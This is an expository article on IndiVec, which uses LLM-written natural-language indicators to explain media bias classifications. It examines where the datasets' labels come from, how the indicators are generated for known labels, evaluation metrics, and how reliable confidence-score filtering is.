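# Natural-language indicators as explanations for media bias classifiers

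## Media bias labels and the classifiers that predict them

Researchers in natural language processing build media bias classifiers, which predict whether a news text is slanted and, often, in which political direction. Most return only a label, but some newer systems add a reason in plain English. In *IndiVec*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a large language model news articles with their labels and had it write some 24,000 short statements about them, called indicators. The system gives a new text the label of the indicators it most resembles and shows the reader those indicators as the explanation. Each indicator justifies a label the article already had, so it matters who assigned that label and on what grounds.

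Researchers do not agree on a definition of media bias. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023), a review that started from 3,140 papers, collects definitions that range from "slanted news coverage" to one-sided, misleading or unfair judgements about a person or an opinion. The slant may be deliberate or not. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues) locates bias in editorial choices about which topics to cover and how to frame them.

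*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes lexical from informational bias, which helps when analyzing single texts. Lexical bias lies in the wording, as when a Fox News report said Paul Ryan faced "a barrage of Biden grins, guffaws, snickers and interruptions". An editor can remove it by changing the words and keeping the content. Informational bias lies in the content, when a tangential, speculative or background detail sways the reader's opinion of someone. For example, a Fox News article on the demand for the release of the Mueller report mentioned that Democratic candidates were also collecting supporters' email addresses, a detail that would be harmless in an article about campaigning.

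A text's leaning is its position on a political axis (left, centre or right), whereas the presence of bias is a yes-or-no judgement. Two editorials on opposite sides of a tax cut have opposite leanings but may be equally biased, and a sneering sentence about a mayor of no known party is biased but has no leaning. Texts labelled "centre" can also be biased. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) state in *We Can Detect Your Bias* that their centre class holds articles biased towards a centrist ideology.

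### Who assigned the labels, and to what

FlipBias, the dataset from which Lin and colleagues built their indicators, comes from AllSides, an American website that sets articles from left, centre and right outlets side by side for each news event. Chen, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Flip the Bias of News Headlines*, collected 2,781 events and 6,447 articles from it. AllSides had rated 247 news portals, and each article inherits the rating of the portal that published it rather than being judged individually. To check these labels, a US news editor labelled headlines from four major portals without reading the articles. He chose left about 3.4 times as often as right for the left-oriented portals, and right 1.9 times as often as left for the right-oriented ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that the outlet labels seem trustworthy. The second ratio is less reassuring, because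 he labelled as left about a third of the right-oriented portals' headlines to which he gave a side, although headlines are limited evidence about whole articles.

ABP (Article Bias Prediction), the dataset of Baly and colleagues, draws on the same website and holds 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, labelled left, centre or right. Baly and colleagues describe these labels as AllSides' judgements of individual articles, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' account of the site. In practice the difference is small, because only 1,080 articles (3.11 percent) carry a label other than their outlet's. A model could therefore be right about 97 percent of the time just by recognising the outlet. To guard against this, Baly and colleagues removed author and outlet names and tested their models on 12 outlets absent from the training data. They also point to an earlier competition on detecting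 extreme partisanship, in which the best systems did better when they ignored 754,000 articles with labels inherited from their outlets and trained only on the small set that people had read and judged.

In the other three datasets, people judged the text itself. For BASIL, Fan and colleagues chose 100 events from 2010 to 2019 and took one article on each event from each of Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post. Two annotators, who did not know which outlet had published which article, marked the spans (stretches of text) that tended to change a reader's feeling towards a main figure in the story. They first worked independently and agreed poorly, scoring 0.34 for informational spans and 0.14 for lexical ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. They then discussed their annotations and produced a joint version with 1,249 informational and 478 lexical spans. Annotators had sometimes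 marked a policy as negative bias because they disliked it. For example, a liberal annotator might mark the mere fact that a politician supports an anti-abortion law.

*Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2022) presents BABE, a dataset of about 3,700 sentences from 14 US outlets, labeled only for bias by word choice. Five trained annotators, all master's students, labeled each sentence biased or non-biased and marked the words responsible. The majority label became the final one. The annotators' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.40. Crowdworkers had reached 0.21 on a 1,700-sentence part of the same material, where they labeled 60 percent of sentences biased, compared with 44 percent for a panel of eight trained annotators. An alpha of 0.40 is high for this field but still modest.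 The annotators disagreed about many sentences even after weeks of training and group discussion, and the majority labels used to train models do not record that disagreement.

For *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) had undergraduates mark which aspects of a policy issue, such as its cost or its morality, an article emphasised. Agreement on the exact spans was low (alpha between 0.08 and 0.23), and the team regarded much of the disagreement as legitimate differences in reading. These figures do not cover the label that bias research mostly uses, which records the tone of the whole article as pro, neutral or anti. To assign this label, coders follow the instructions in *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020). They imagine a staunch supporter and a staunch opponent of the policy and decide which of them would be pleased to see the article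 in print. Even straight reporting can therefore be labelled pro or anti. For example, a news item about a study linking smoking to further cancers counts as implicitly anti-smoking. The label also does not indicate a political leaning, because "pro" means in favour of guns on one issue and in favour of climate legislation on another.

### From many labels to two

Lin and colleagues reduced the labels in four of the datasets to biased and non-biased so that they could test one method on all the datasets. They kept ABP's three classes. The relabeling follows *Introducing MBIB* (Wessel, Horych and colleagues, 2023), which presents a benchmark of 22 bias datasets and merges "left" and "right" into "biased" so that all of them share one simple format.

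| Dataset | What carries the original label | Who assigned it | What counts as biased | Share biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipBias | Outlet, passed down to its articles | AllSides | Left or right | 76.5% |
| BASIL | Span, passed up to its sentence | Two annotators, after discussion | Any lexical or informational span | 19.6% |
| BABE | Sentence | Majority of trained annotators | Labelled biased | 49.3% |
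| Media Frames Corpus | Article | Student coders with a codebook | Pro or anti tone | 84.5% |
| ABP | Article, by its creators' account | AllSides | Not reduced | – |

The word "biased" has four different meanings here, and the shares in the last column reflect definitions and sampling at least as much as they reflect journalism. BABE is near one half because its creators picked sentences by hand and aimed for more biased than neutral ones. The Media Frames Corpus is at 84.5 percent because an article counts as biased if it would please one side. In FlipBias, "non-biased" means that AllSides rates the outlet as centre, and CNN's website alone supplied 776 of the 1,517 centre articles, so a model could score well on that dataset by learning to recognise CNN's style. Doubtful labels also affect more than the test scores, because a language model told to justify one will store its reason under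 that label.

### How a model assigns a label

A text classifier is a program that scores each possible label for a text and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers usually build one by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, such as Google's BERT, and training it further on labelled examples. This training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its output match the labels as closely as possible. The resulting classifier tends to do well on texts like the training examples but may do poorly on others. In zero-shot prompting, the researcher instead gives a language model the text and asks whether it is biased, without providing any labelled examples. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved examples to the question. Lin and colleagues compared IndiVec with fine-tuned BERT and with prompted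 GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is several generations old by late 2026.

IndiVec itself compares texts by means of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. The one in IndiVec has 1,536 numbers, but two are enough to show the principle. Suppose that "mocks the senator" has the embedding a = (3, 4), "describes the senator with contempt" has b = (4, 3), and "cites two government reports" has c = (4, −3). Each list is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

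cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products. This sum is then divided by the bottom line, which is the product of the arrows' lengths. For a and b this gives (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For a and c it gives (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the two arrows are at right angles. Lin and colleagues label this quantity "distance" in their formula, though a higher value means the texts are closer.

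### Measuring accuracy

Suppose that 100 sentences include 20 biased ones, roughly the proportion in BASIL, and that a classifier produces these counts:

| | Classifier answers "biased" | Classifier answers "non-biased" |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled biased | 10 | 10 |
| Labelled non-biased | 15 | 65 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's "biased" answers that are correct, here 10 of 25, or 0.40. Recall is the share of the biased sentences that it found, here 10 of 20, or 0.50. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.44 for the biased class. F1 for the non-biased class, calculated the same way, is 0.84.

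Macro F1 is the plain average of these two class scores, 0.64, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. (Wessel and colleagues use "macro F1" to mean an average over datasets instead.) Micro F1 is calculated from all the decisions pooled together. When each text has exactly one label, it equals the share of correct answers, here 75 of 100, or 0.75.

The choice between these measures matters a great deal when the classes are uneven. A program that always answered "non-biased" would reach a micro F1 of 0.80 on the same 100 sentences, better than the classifier above, without finding a single biased one. Its macro F1 would be only 0.44. Something close to this happened when Lin and colleagues gave BASIL to GPT-3.5 with zero-shot prompting: micro F1 was 0.81, and recall on biased sentences was 0.02. BERT, fine-tuned on FlipBias, failed in the opposite direction and called practically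 every BASIL sentence biased, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.19. (Its micro and macro F1 appear to have changed places in the published results, since a model that always answers "biased" must have a micro F1 equal to its precision.)

F1 on the biased class alone, which Lin and colleagues rely on heavily, has the reverse weakness. A classifier that always answers "biased" scores about 0.33 on BASIL, 0.66 on BABE and 0.92 on the Media Frames Corpus, so a real system's scores should be compared with these baselines. On FlipBias, it scores about 0.75. That score would be 0.87 if the test set matched the full dataset, where 76.5 percent of articles are biased. But Lin and colleagues used the events with both a left and a right article to write indicators, and their published scores imply that only about 60 percent of the remaining test articles are biased.

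Fine-tuned models do fairly well when they are trained on suitable labelled examples. Spinde and colleagues reported a macro F1 of 0.804 on BABE. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached 0.863 with RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*. The 2026 study used a balanced subset of the sentences, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

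### What a bare label leaves out

Even a correct label of "biased" doesn't identify the kind of bias, so a journalist can't tell from it how to revise the text. A journalist can fix lexical bias by replacing a word, but fixing informational bias means dropping a detail or adding a missing one, and finding that detail may require reading what other outlets wrote about the event. The label also gives readers nothing to check against the text, so they can only trust it or ignore it. Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 evaluation that journalists may dismiss an unexplained flag and that policymakers may misapply it. One of BABE's creators had already named the question of why a passage might be biased as future work in *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021).

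A rationale is meant to give the reason for a label. It can be a marked passage, like the words that BABE's annotators highlighted, or a written statement, like an indicator. Marked words show where the bias is supposed to be, but the reader has to work out what is wrong with them. A statement can explain what is wrong, and can also describe faults that don't appear in any single word, such as a one-sided choice of sources. A rationale may be plausible, meaning that people would accept it as the reason, without being faithful to what produced the label.

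One BABE sentence reports that a Biden presidency could repair relations with Mexico, which had suffered since Donald Trump opened his first campaign by "tarring" Mexican migrants as rapists and gun runners. Experts labeled the sentence "biased", but Lin and colleagues saw no obvious bias in it. IndiVec's language model, which did not have the label, generated a description saying that the sentence describes Trump's statements negatively. A reader can check this description against the word "tarring" and decide whether the word is a slur or a fair summary of what Trump said.

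## What an indicator is and how a language model writes one

An indicator is a short statement that a language model writes about a text after receiving the text's bias label, and that the system stores together with that label. Lin and colleagues print three examples from IndiVec's database, each with a category and a leaning:

- Neutral, on sources and citations: "Nielsen viewer data, TechCrunch online viewership"
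- Left, on coverage and balance: "Focuses on Republican Party divisions and criticisms of Trump"
- Right, on tone and language: "Uses positive language to describe the expungement process" and what it might achieve

The statement about Republican divisions gives the reader something to check and a weak reason for the leaning, although a conservative opponent of Trump could have written the same article. The statement about Nielsen data only lists sources. The statement about expungement does not clearly support the leaning. FlipBias dates from 2018, so "expungement" most likely refers to clearing criminal records, a reform with supporters in both parties. The label "right" reflects AllSides' rating of the outlet, and the indicator repeats it.

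### Frames, marked words, rationales and concepts

Topic frames are much coarser than indicators. The Media Frames Corpus has 15 of them, such as "Economic" and "Cultural identity", and a scheme for headlines about gun violence has seven, such as "Mental health". One article may call a higher minimum wage a burden on small firms and another may call it overdue relief for the poor. Both have an economic frame, so a classifier can't determine from the frame alone which way either article leans. Lin and colleagues wrote indicators to supply that information.

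Marked words stay closer to the text than an indicator does. In the standard format, which *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) sets out for hate speech, a rationale is a list of ones and zeros with one entry for each token (a word or piece of a word). A one means that most annotators chose that token as evidence. For the BABE sentence about Trump "tarring" Mexican migrants, the list might have a one only at "tarring". Such a rationale can't misrepresent what the text contains, but it is useless for any other article. An indicator is in the model's own words, so it can apply to other articles but can also misdescribe the original.

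An indicator starts as a model's free-text rationale for one article's label. The system then separates it from that article and uses it to label others. For example, "Uses negative language to describe Donald Trump's actions and behavior" was first written about an article in FlipBias, and IndiVec later showed it as the closest match for part of the BABE sentence. The reader sees the indicator without the article that prompted it, and any mistake in the original rationale recurs wherever the indicator matches.

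A yes-or-no concept is a question that a researcher asks about every text, such as "Does the article quote only one party?" The researcher can then count how often the answer is yes among left, right and neutral texts and weight the concept accordingly, as concept bottleneck models do. Nobody checks an indicator against every text, so the database records that one article labelled right was positive about expungement, but not how many articles labelled left were too.

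### From labelled article to stored statement

Lin and colleagues set aside 1,228 FlipBias articles for testing and used GPT-3.5 to write the indicators from the remaining 5,200 or so. Each prompt contained an article, its label and a guide to five categories of bias. The guide describes each category and gives an example of it for each leaning.

| Category | What the model should check | Left-leaning example | Right-leaning example |
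|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and language | Charged words, stereotypes, inflammatory rhetoric | "Exploitation" and "corporate greed" in economic coverage | "Individual liberty" and "free-market solutions" in social policy coverage |
| Sources and citations | Whether the sources mostly support one side | Progressive think tanks, left-wing academics | Conservative publications, libertarian think tanks |
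| Coverage and balance | Whether the article favours one perspective | Hardships of marginalised communities, with few counterarguments | Benefits of smaller government, with few drawbacks |
| Agenda and framing | Whether the article promotes a political agenda | Climate change as a crisis that needs government action | Tax cuts as essential for growth |
| Examples and analogies | Whether comparisons are biased or misleading | Inequality as a "wealth gap chasm" | The "burdened taxpayer" |

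The neutral examples describe the absence of these faults, such as a balanced tone or sources from different political backgrounds.

After the guide, the prompt instructs the model to label the text with bias indicators "to identify the political leaning", and then states the leaning. The prompt presents the leaning as a fact and gives the model no option to answer that the article shows no sign of it.

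The guide also describes what left and right look like before the model reads the article. A model given an article on climate policy with the label "left" can use a ready-made statement about urgency and government action. With the label "neutral", it can always answer that the article maintains a balanced tone. The guide does help classification. Without its descriptions and examples, F1 on the biased class fell from 0.669 to 0.576 on FlipBias and from 0.825 to 0.565 on the Media Frames Corpus, though it hardly changed on BASIL. But we can't tell from the higher scores whether the statements came from the articles or from the guide.

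Lin and colleagues then deleted indicators that conflicted with the supplied label, but they don't describe how. *SMARTER* (2025), on detecting toxic posts, includes an example of such a conflict, in which a model writes that a post demeans gay people and meets the definition of hate speech, then concludes that the post is "Normal". In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had a model write rationales for the known labels of 34 Chinese-language datasets and end each one with a verdict. They discarded any rationale whose verdict differed from the label. Lin and colleagues could have run a similar check, because the indicators printed in IndiVec end with a leaning.

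This kind of check only tests whether a statement agrees with the label. It keeps false statements that agree with the label, and when the label is wrong, it removes correct statements that contradict it. *HateXScore* (2026) describes a post calling for hatred of white people that a dataset labels non-hateful, probably by oversight. A language model classified the post as hateful and gave a sound explanation, and *HateXScore* recommends that a person review such conflicts. IndiVec's procedure would discard the explanation because it conflicts with the label.

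The result was 24,272 indicators, which Lin and colleagues then filtered further by confidence score. The indicators average 15.9 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. The model probably wrote about one for each category, since there are between four and five per article. In *IndiTag*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed the same generation procedure for an online tool that lets users analyse and annotate articles.

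The five categories hold similar numbers of indicators, but the leanings are unevenly spread. Indicators about sources and about examples tend to be neutral, and Lin and colleagues conclude that texts with specific sources and examples are more likely to be neutral. It also seems likely that the model often wrote "neutral" next to a statement about an article labelled left or right and that the deletion step did not remove it, in which case some stored labels come from the model rather than from the article's label. FlipBias has 1,517 centre articles, and about 490 of them are in the test set, so only about a fifth of the articles used for generation were centre articles. If every indicator had kept its article's label, and each article had supplied about one per category, only about a fifth of the indicators in each category would be neutral.

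### A wire report with the wrong label

An indicator can explain a label only if it is true of its text and its truth supports the label. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several qualities of a rationale, including plausibility, consistency with the source (not contradicting it) and freedom from hallucination (adding nothing that the source lacks). An indicator can have all of these qualities and still be no reason for its label. For example, IndiVec's database contains the indicator "No specific sources or citations provided", which would fit a careless article of any leaning.

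One of Lin and colleagues' test cases is a Reuters report that Russia had been banned from the 2018 Winter Olympics over doping. FlipBias labels it non-biased. But news agencies sell the same text to many outlets. If an outlet rated left had run the report unchanged, the same words would have gotten the outlet's label, "left", and the model would have had to find indicators for that label.

The model might write that the article uses strong language about Russian cheating, relies on Olympic officials and concentrates on the evidence against Russia. These statements could be true, since the article does mention "unprecedented systematic manipulation", but they would be equally true under the label "neutral" and have nothing to do with the American left. The database would still store them as signs of a left-leaning text, and later articles about doping could match them. The model might also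 invent a slant, such as that the article presents the ban as a triumph of international regulation. The best answer would be that the article has a balanced tone and is neutral. If the deletion step treats "neutral" as a conflict with "left", it removes that answer and keeps the others.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that an indicator's label can be wrong, which they attribute to errors in the dataset's labels and to the language model's imperfect ability to tell neutral from biased content. How much harm the errors do depends on how readily the model follows a wrong label. Researchers have studied this tendency mainly in other fields.

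### What models write when they already have the answer

Writing rationales for known labels is an established technique. *Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 2018 study that collected explanations from people who already had the correct labels. It also cites STaR (2022), in which a model writes reasoning towards a known answer and then trains on that reasoning. The paper's own system stores its rationales in a knowledge base and uses them for new inputs, much as IndiVec does.

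The technique works well when the labels are right. Shi and colleagues had two annotators score rationales from different prompts and found that adding the correct label to the prompt greatly improved the rationales. They think the label helps because the model no longer has to find the answer as well as explain it.

Shi and colleagues also tried a wrong label. They gave the model two questions that asked what "lily" means in slightly different words, and labeled them unmatched. The model wrote that both seemed to ask the same thing, then that some broader context might call for a more precise expression, and concluded that the questions didn't completely match. Shi and colleagues found such rationales redundant and incoherent, so they had three language models check the labels of the full collection and sent the doubtful ones to human reviewers. Readers can see the problem in this case because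 the rationale is long. An indicator of a dozen words would contain only the conclusion, perhaps that the questions "differ in expression", and would seem reasonable.

Researchers disagree about whether the model should see the label. *LIREx* (2020), which deals with whether one sentence follows from another, reports that GPT-2 produced spurious explanations when it had to justify a given label, and that leaving the label out reduced them. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) instead trains its model to be as uncertain as possible about the explanation when the label is hidden. Using the label suits explanations of a classifier's decision, which should change when the decision changes, but leaving it out suits indicators better because they should describe the article, which stays the same when AllSides revises an outlet's rating.

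In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared rationales written with and without the label. They showed four models pictures paired with messages such as "Do not smoke" and had them explain why each picture was or was not persuasive. The two sets of rationales were 91.6 percent similar on an embedding-based measure, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the label may have had little influence on the content.

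The figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison includes only cases in which the model had already guessed the label correctly on its own, so the label added no new information. It leaves out the risky cases, in which the model has to justify a label it would not have chosen. Two rationales that reach the same verdict on the same picture will also resemble each other anyway. A second similarity measure, BERTScore, gave 91.8 percent, but only 51.4 percent after rescaling to discount the similarity that even unrelated texts show.

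Lee and colleagues also edited the pictures to weaken the details the rationales cited. This lowered the model's confidence in its verdict in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 53.5 percent for irrelevant edits. The cited details therefore seem to have had some connection with the verdicts, but this test, too, covered only pictures the model had judged correctly. Lee and colleagues state that they cannot rule out that the rationales were after-the-fact justifications.

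Another of their results is more relevant to wrong labels. They trained smaller models to write a rationale before giving a verdict, and had AI judges check whether each rationale fitted both the picture and the verdict. Depending on the model, 74 to 81 percent of the wrong verdicts came with a rationale that passed both checks. These models chose the wrong verdict themselves, whereas IndiVec's model is given its label, but the result still shows how often a model can support a wrong answer with accurate observations.

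The study closest to IndiVec's situation is *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States to rate the tweets and explanations from 1 to 5. The table shows how people rated the soundness of the explanations from the plain prompt, which asked only for the reason.

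| Tweet's label in the dataset | Explanation that it is hateful | Explanation that it is not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 3.70 | 2.35 |
| Not hateful | 3.49 | 3.14 |

The explanation that contradicted the label did much worse than the correct one for hateful tweets, but people found it sounder for non-hateful tweets. Wang and colleagues note that some non-hateful tweets contain slurs, which makes a non-hateful reading harder to defend. The annotators had also disagreed on half of the 100 tweets, so some of the "wrong" explanations supported a reading that one annotator in three shared. News articles may have a milder form of the same problem, since most contain a loaded word or leave out somebody's view, and a model can cite either as bias.

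The explanations also changed people's judgements. The average hatefulness rating of non-hateful tweets rose from 3.16 to 3.64 when people read an argument that the tweets were hateful, and the rating of hateful tweets fell from 3.96 to 3.57 when people read an argument that they were not. When people saw both arguments together, the averages barely changed. GPT-3 is very old as of late 2026. Newer models might reject a wrong label more often, but they might also write more persuasive arguments for it.

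### The flipped-label test

A similar experiment could settle the question for bias indicators, starting with a few hundred articles whose leaning several people had judged from the text without knowing the outlet. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) similarly relabelled 1,600 tweets for *Explain the Flag* because the existing labels didn't always fit their definition of hate speech.

The researchers would then run IndiVec's prompt on each article with each of the labels "left", "right" and "neutral" and with no label, apply the deletion step and count the remaining indicators. Annotators who know neither the outlet nor the supplied label would read the article and decide whether each indicator is true of it and which leaning, if any, the indicator points to. Agency reports would be especially useful because outlets with different ratings publish the same text, so it already has different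 labels without the researchers changing them.

If few indicators survive under the wrong labels, the article limits what the model will write, so an indicator is some evidence about the article's text. If many survive but annotators find them false, the model is inventing faults and the deletion step doesn't catch them. If many survive and are true, as in the Olympic example, they describe the article accurately, but the leanings attached to them mean little.

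The survival rates also show how far wrong labels would contaminate the database. Let e be the share of articles with a wrong label, s the share of indicators that survive when the label is right, and f the share that survive when it is wrong. If the model writes equally many indicators in both cases, the share of stored indicators with a wrong label is:

e × f / (e × f + (1 − e) × s)

Suppose that one article in five has a wrong label and that 90 percent of the indicators written under correct labels survive (s = 0.9). If indicators written under wrong labels survive at the same rate (f = 0.9), they make up 0.18 / 0.90, or 20 percent, of the surviving indicators. If only a tenth of them survive (f = 0.1), they make up 0.02 / 0.74, or about 3 percent.

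The run without a label would show what the model writes when it isn't given the answer. This needs no new method, because IndiVec already writes label-free statements, called descriptors, about the texts it classifies. The run should include the articles the model gets wrong, which Lee and colleagues' comparison left out.

People can probably judge whether a statement is true of a text more reliably than whether the text is biased. When three members of Lee and colleagues' team judged whether rationales fitted the pictures, their agreement was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for BABE's bias labels on a similar scale. An AI judge could do some of the checking. On a further 300 rationales, a majority of the human annotators accepted 238 of the 247 that GPT-6 Astra accepted, but also 33 of the 53 that it rejected, so people would still have to read the rejected ones.

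If wrong labels turned out to produce convincing indicators, the developers could have the model write its statements and its own verdict without seeing the label, and keep only the articles where the verdict matches the dataset's label. But the database would then contain only the kinds of bias that the model can recognise without the label.

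## Filtering indicators by confidence and by clustering

Lin and colleagues filtered their indicators before using them. For IndiVec, they had GPT-3.5 rate each indicator and dropped those with low scores. IndiTag adds a second filter, which groups indicators with similar embeddings and keeps one from each group. Both filters affect the labels as well as the explanations, because the systems label a new text by a majority vote among the stored indicators closest to it.

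### Four things a confidence score could measure

GPT-3.5 scored the 24,272 indicators from 1 to 10, with a mean of 6.82. Lin and colleagues dropped the 4,895 indicators that scored below 6, about a fifth, and kept 19,377. If the scores are whole numbers, the dropped indicators averaged at most 5, so the rest averaged at least 7.3. Because the cutoff is less than one point below the overall mean, many indicators probably scored close to it, and rating them slightly higher or lower could change which ones are kept.

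Lin and colleagues describe the score as confidence in an indicator's ability to "signify bias or non-bias", but they don't print the prompt. The score could reflect at least four properties.

The confidence score could measure whether an indicator is true. For example, "Uses positive language to describe the expungement process" is true if the original article did so. GPT-3.5 could judge this only if it was given the article, and Lin and colleagues don't mention supplying it at this step.

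An indicator's strength as a sign of a label depends on how often it also holds for articles with other labels. For example, if a statement is true of 30 out of 100 right-leaning articles and 10 out of 100 left-leaning ones, an article that fits it is more likely to lean right. If it were true of 30 in each group, it would not be evidence of either leaning. GPT-3.5 did not have such counts.

Typicality is how common a statement is among articles with a given label, regardless of how common it is among other articles. "Criticises a politician" might hold for 60 out of 100 articles on either side, which makes it typical of both and useless for telling them apart. "Calls the estate tax a death tax" might hold for only 2 out of 100 right-leaning articles but almost no left-leaning ones, so it would be rare but strong evidence that an article leans right. A model may favour familiar statements,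 such as one about "corporate greed", a phrase from the guide in IndiVec's prompt.

GPT-3.5 both generated and scored the indicators, so a high score may only mean that it would generate the same indicators again.

### Results without verification

Lin and colleagues tested their checks, which they call verification, by removing them. Their results table is easy to misread because it has two rows for removing verification. In one, only verification is missing. The other is indented under a version without the guide to the five bias categories, so it lacks both. The table below arranges the F1 scores on the biased class by what each version contains.

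| Version | FlipBias | BASIL | BABE | Media Frames Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide and verification | 0.669 | 0.335 | 0.700 | 0.825 |
| Guide only | 0.661 | 0.308 | 0.685 | 0.771 |
| Verification only | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.639 | 0.565 |
| Neither | 0.586 | 0.339 | 0.643 | 0.610 |

Verification raises F1 on every dataset when the guide is used and lowers it on every dataset when it isn't. Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to higher-quality indicators, but a filter that separates good indicators from bad ones should also help a worse collection, which has more bad ones to remove.

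Verification has its largest effect on the Media Frames Corpus, and the results there suggest another explanation. Precision stays between 0.869 and 0.876 in all four versions, while recall ranges from 0.417 to 0.786. F1 therefore depends almost entirely on how often the system answers "biased". Verification could make that answer more frequent by removing a larger share of the neutral indicators than of the left and right ones, which would leave fewer votes for "non-biased". Lin and colleagues don't report the leanings of the indicators they dropped.

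The BABE results support the quality explanation better, because verification raised precision from 0.604 to 0.629 and barely changed recall. On FlipBias, recall rose only from 0.705 to 0.716, which amounts to about eight more biased articles found.

We can't attribute any of these changes to the confidence score alone, because verification also deletes indicators that conflict with their label, and Lin and colleagues don't report results with only one of the two steps removed. They also don't compare the confidence filter with dropping a fifth of the indicators at random.

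### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Some of the most favourable evidence for filtering by confidence comes from *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o inferred from online posts whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Macro F1 was around 0.5, no better than guessing, for the posts with the lowest confidence ratings and above 0.8 for those with the highest. When the researchers combined the verdicts on each writer's posts, voting only among the posts with the highest ratings gave the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons, ahead of a plain majority vote and a vote weighted by confidence.

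IndiVec could also use its scores as weights in the vote, but they were produced differently. GPT-4o rated its own answer about a text it could read, without being given the correct answer, whereas IndiVec's scores came from GPT-3.5 rating general statements it had written to fit known labels.

Other studies measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. If a model states 90 percent confidence for 100 answers and gets 70 right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

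*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models on 18 labelling tasks, including stance and political ideology. The table shows median results for four of the models over the 15 tasks in the main comparison.

| Model | Calibration error | Share of items with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
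| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 0.86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 0.64 |

The best of these models would probably make a better filter than GPT-3.5, but a cutoff chosen for one model won't suit another, and it may not suit a different task. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible label instead of text. Jev was well calibrated on features of Indian English, with an error of 0.063. But on empathy in peer-support conversations, it was at least 90 percent confident about 78 percent of the items and got only 38 percent of those right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each concept researchers want to measure. Nobody has published such a check for bias indicators.

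Confidence scores also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) reports scores that rarely fell below 7 on a scale from 1 to 9, even on datasets where the models did badly. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models tuned to follow instructions stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test. GPT-3.5's mean of 6.82 is less extreme, but a mean can't show whether the scores rank the indicators correctly.

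Two results suggest that familiarity can raise confidence without raising accuracy. In the readability study, a Llama model was more accurate on French encyclopedia articles than on English ones (0.947 against 0.887) but less confident (7.6 against 8.0). In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a task about humorous misspellings of names and suspected that confidence rose with how familiar the spelling looked, even when the answer was wrong. If GPT-3.5 rated indicators similarly, it would have favoured stock phrases about the left and right.

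Zhang and colleagues also compared the stated confidence of 30 models with the probability that each model assigned internally to its answer. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. A model's stated confidence may therefore be a poor measure even of how strongly it favours its own answer.

Rewording the prompt can also change which indicators pass a confidence cutoff. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones well overall, with a randomly chosen correct answer scoring higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95 percent of the time. But when the researchers reworded the request for a score and kept the answers fixed, 4 to 9 percent of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. At that rate, rewording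 IndiVec's prompt would move roughly 1,000 to 2,200 indicators across the cutoff.

Meyer and colleagues also had each model answer every question three more times. One model repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and the other repeated two of its eight. These numbers are small, but they show that a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Meyer and colleagues also found several errors in the reference answers, and correcting them made the models look noticeably better calibrated. Bias labels are harder to correct than trivia answers, which people can look up, because trained annotators often disagree about the right label.

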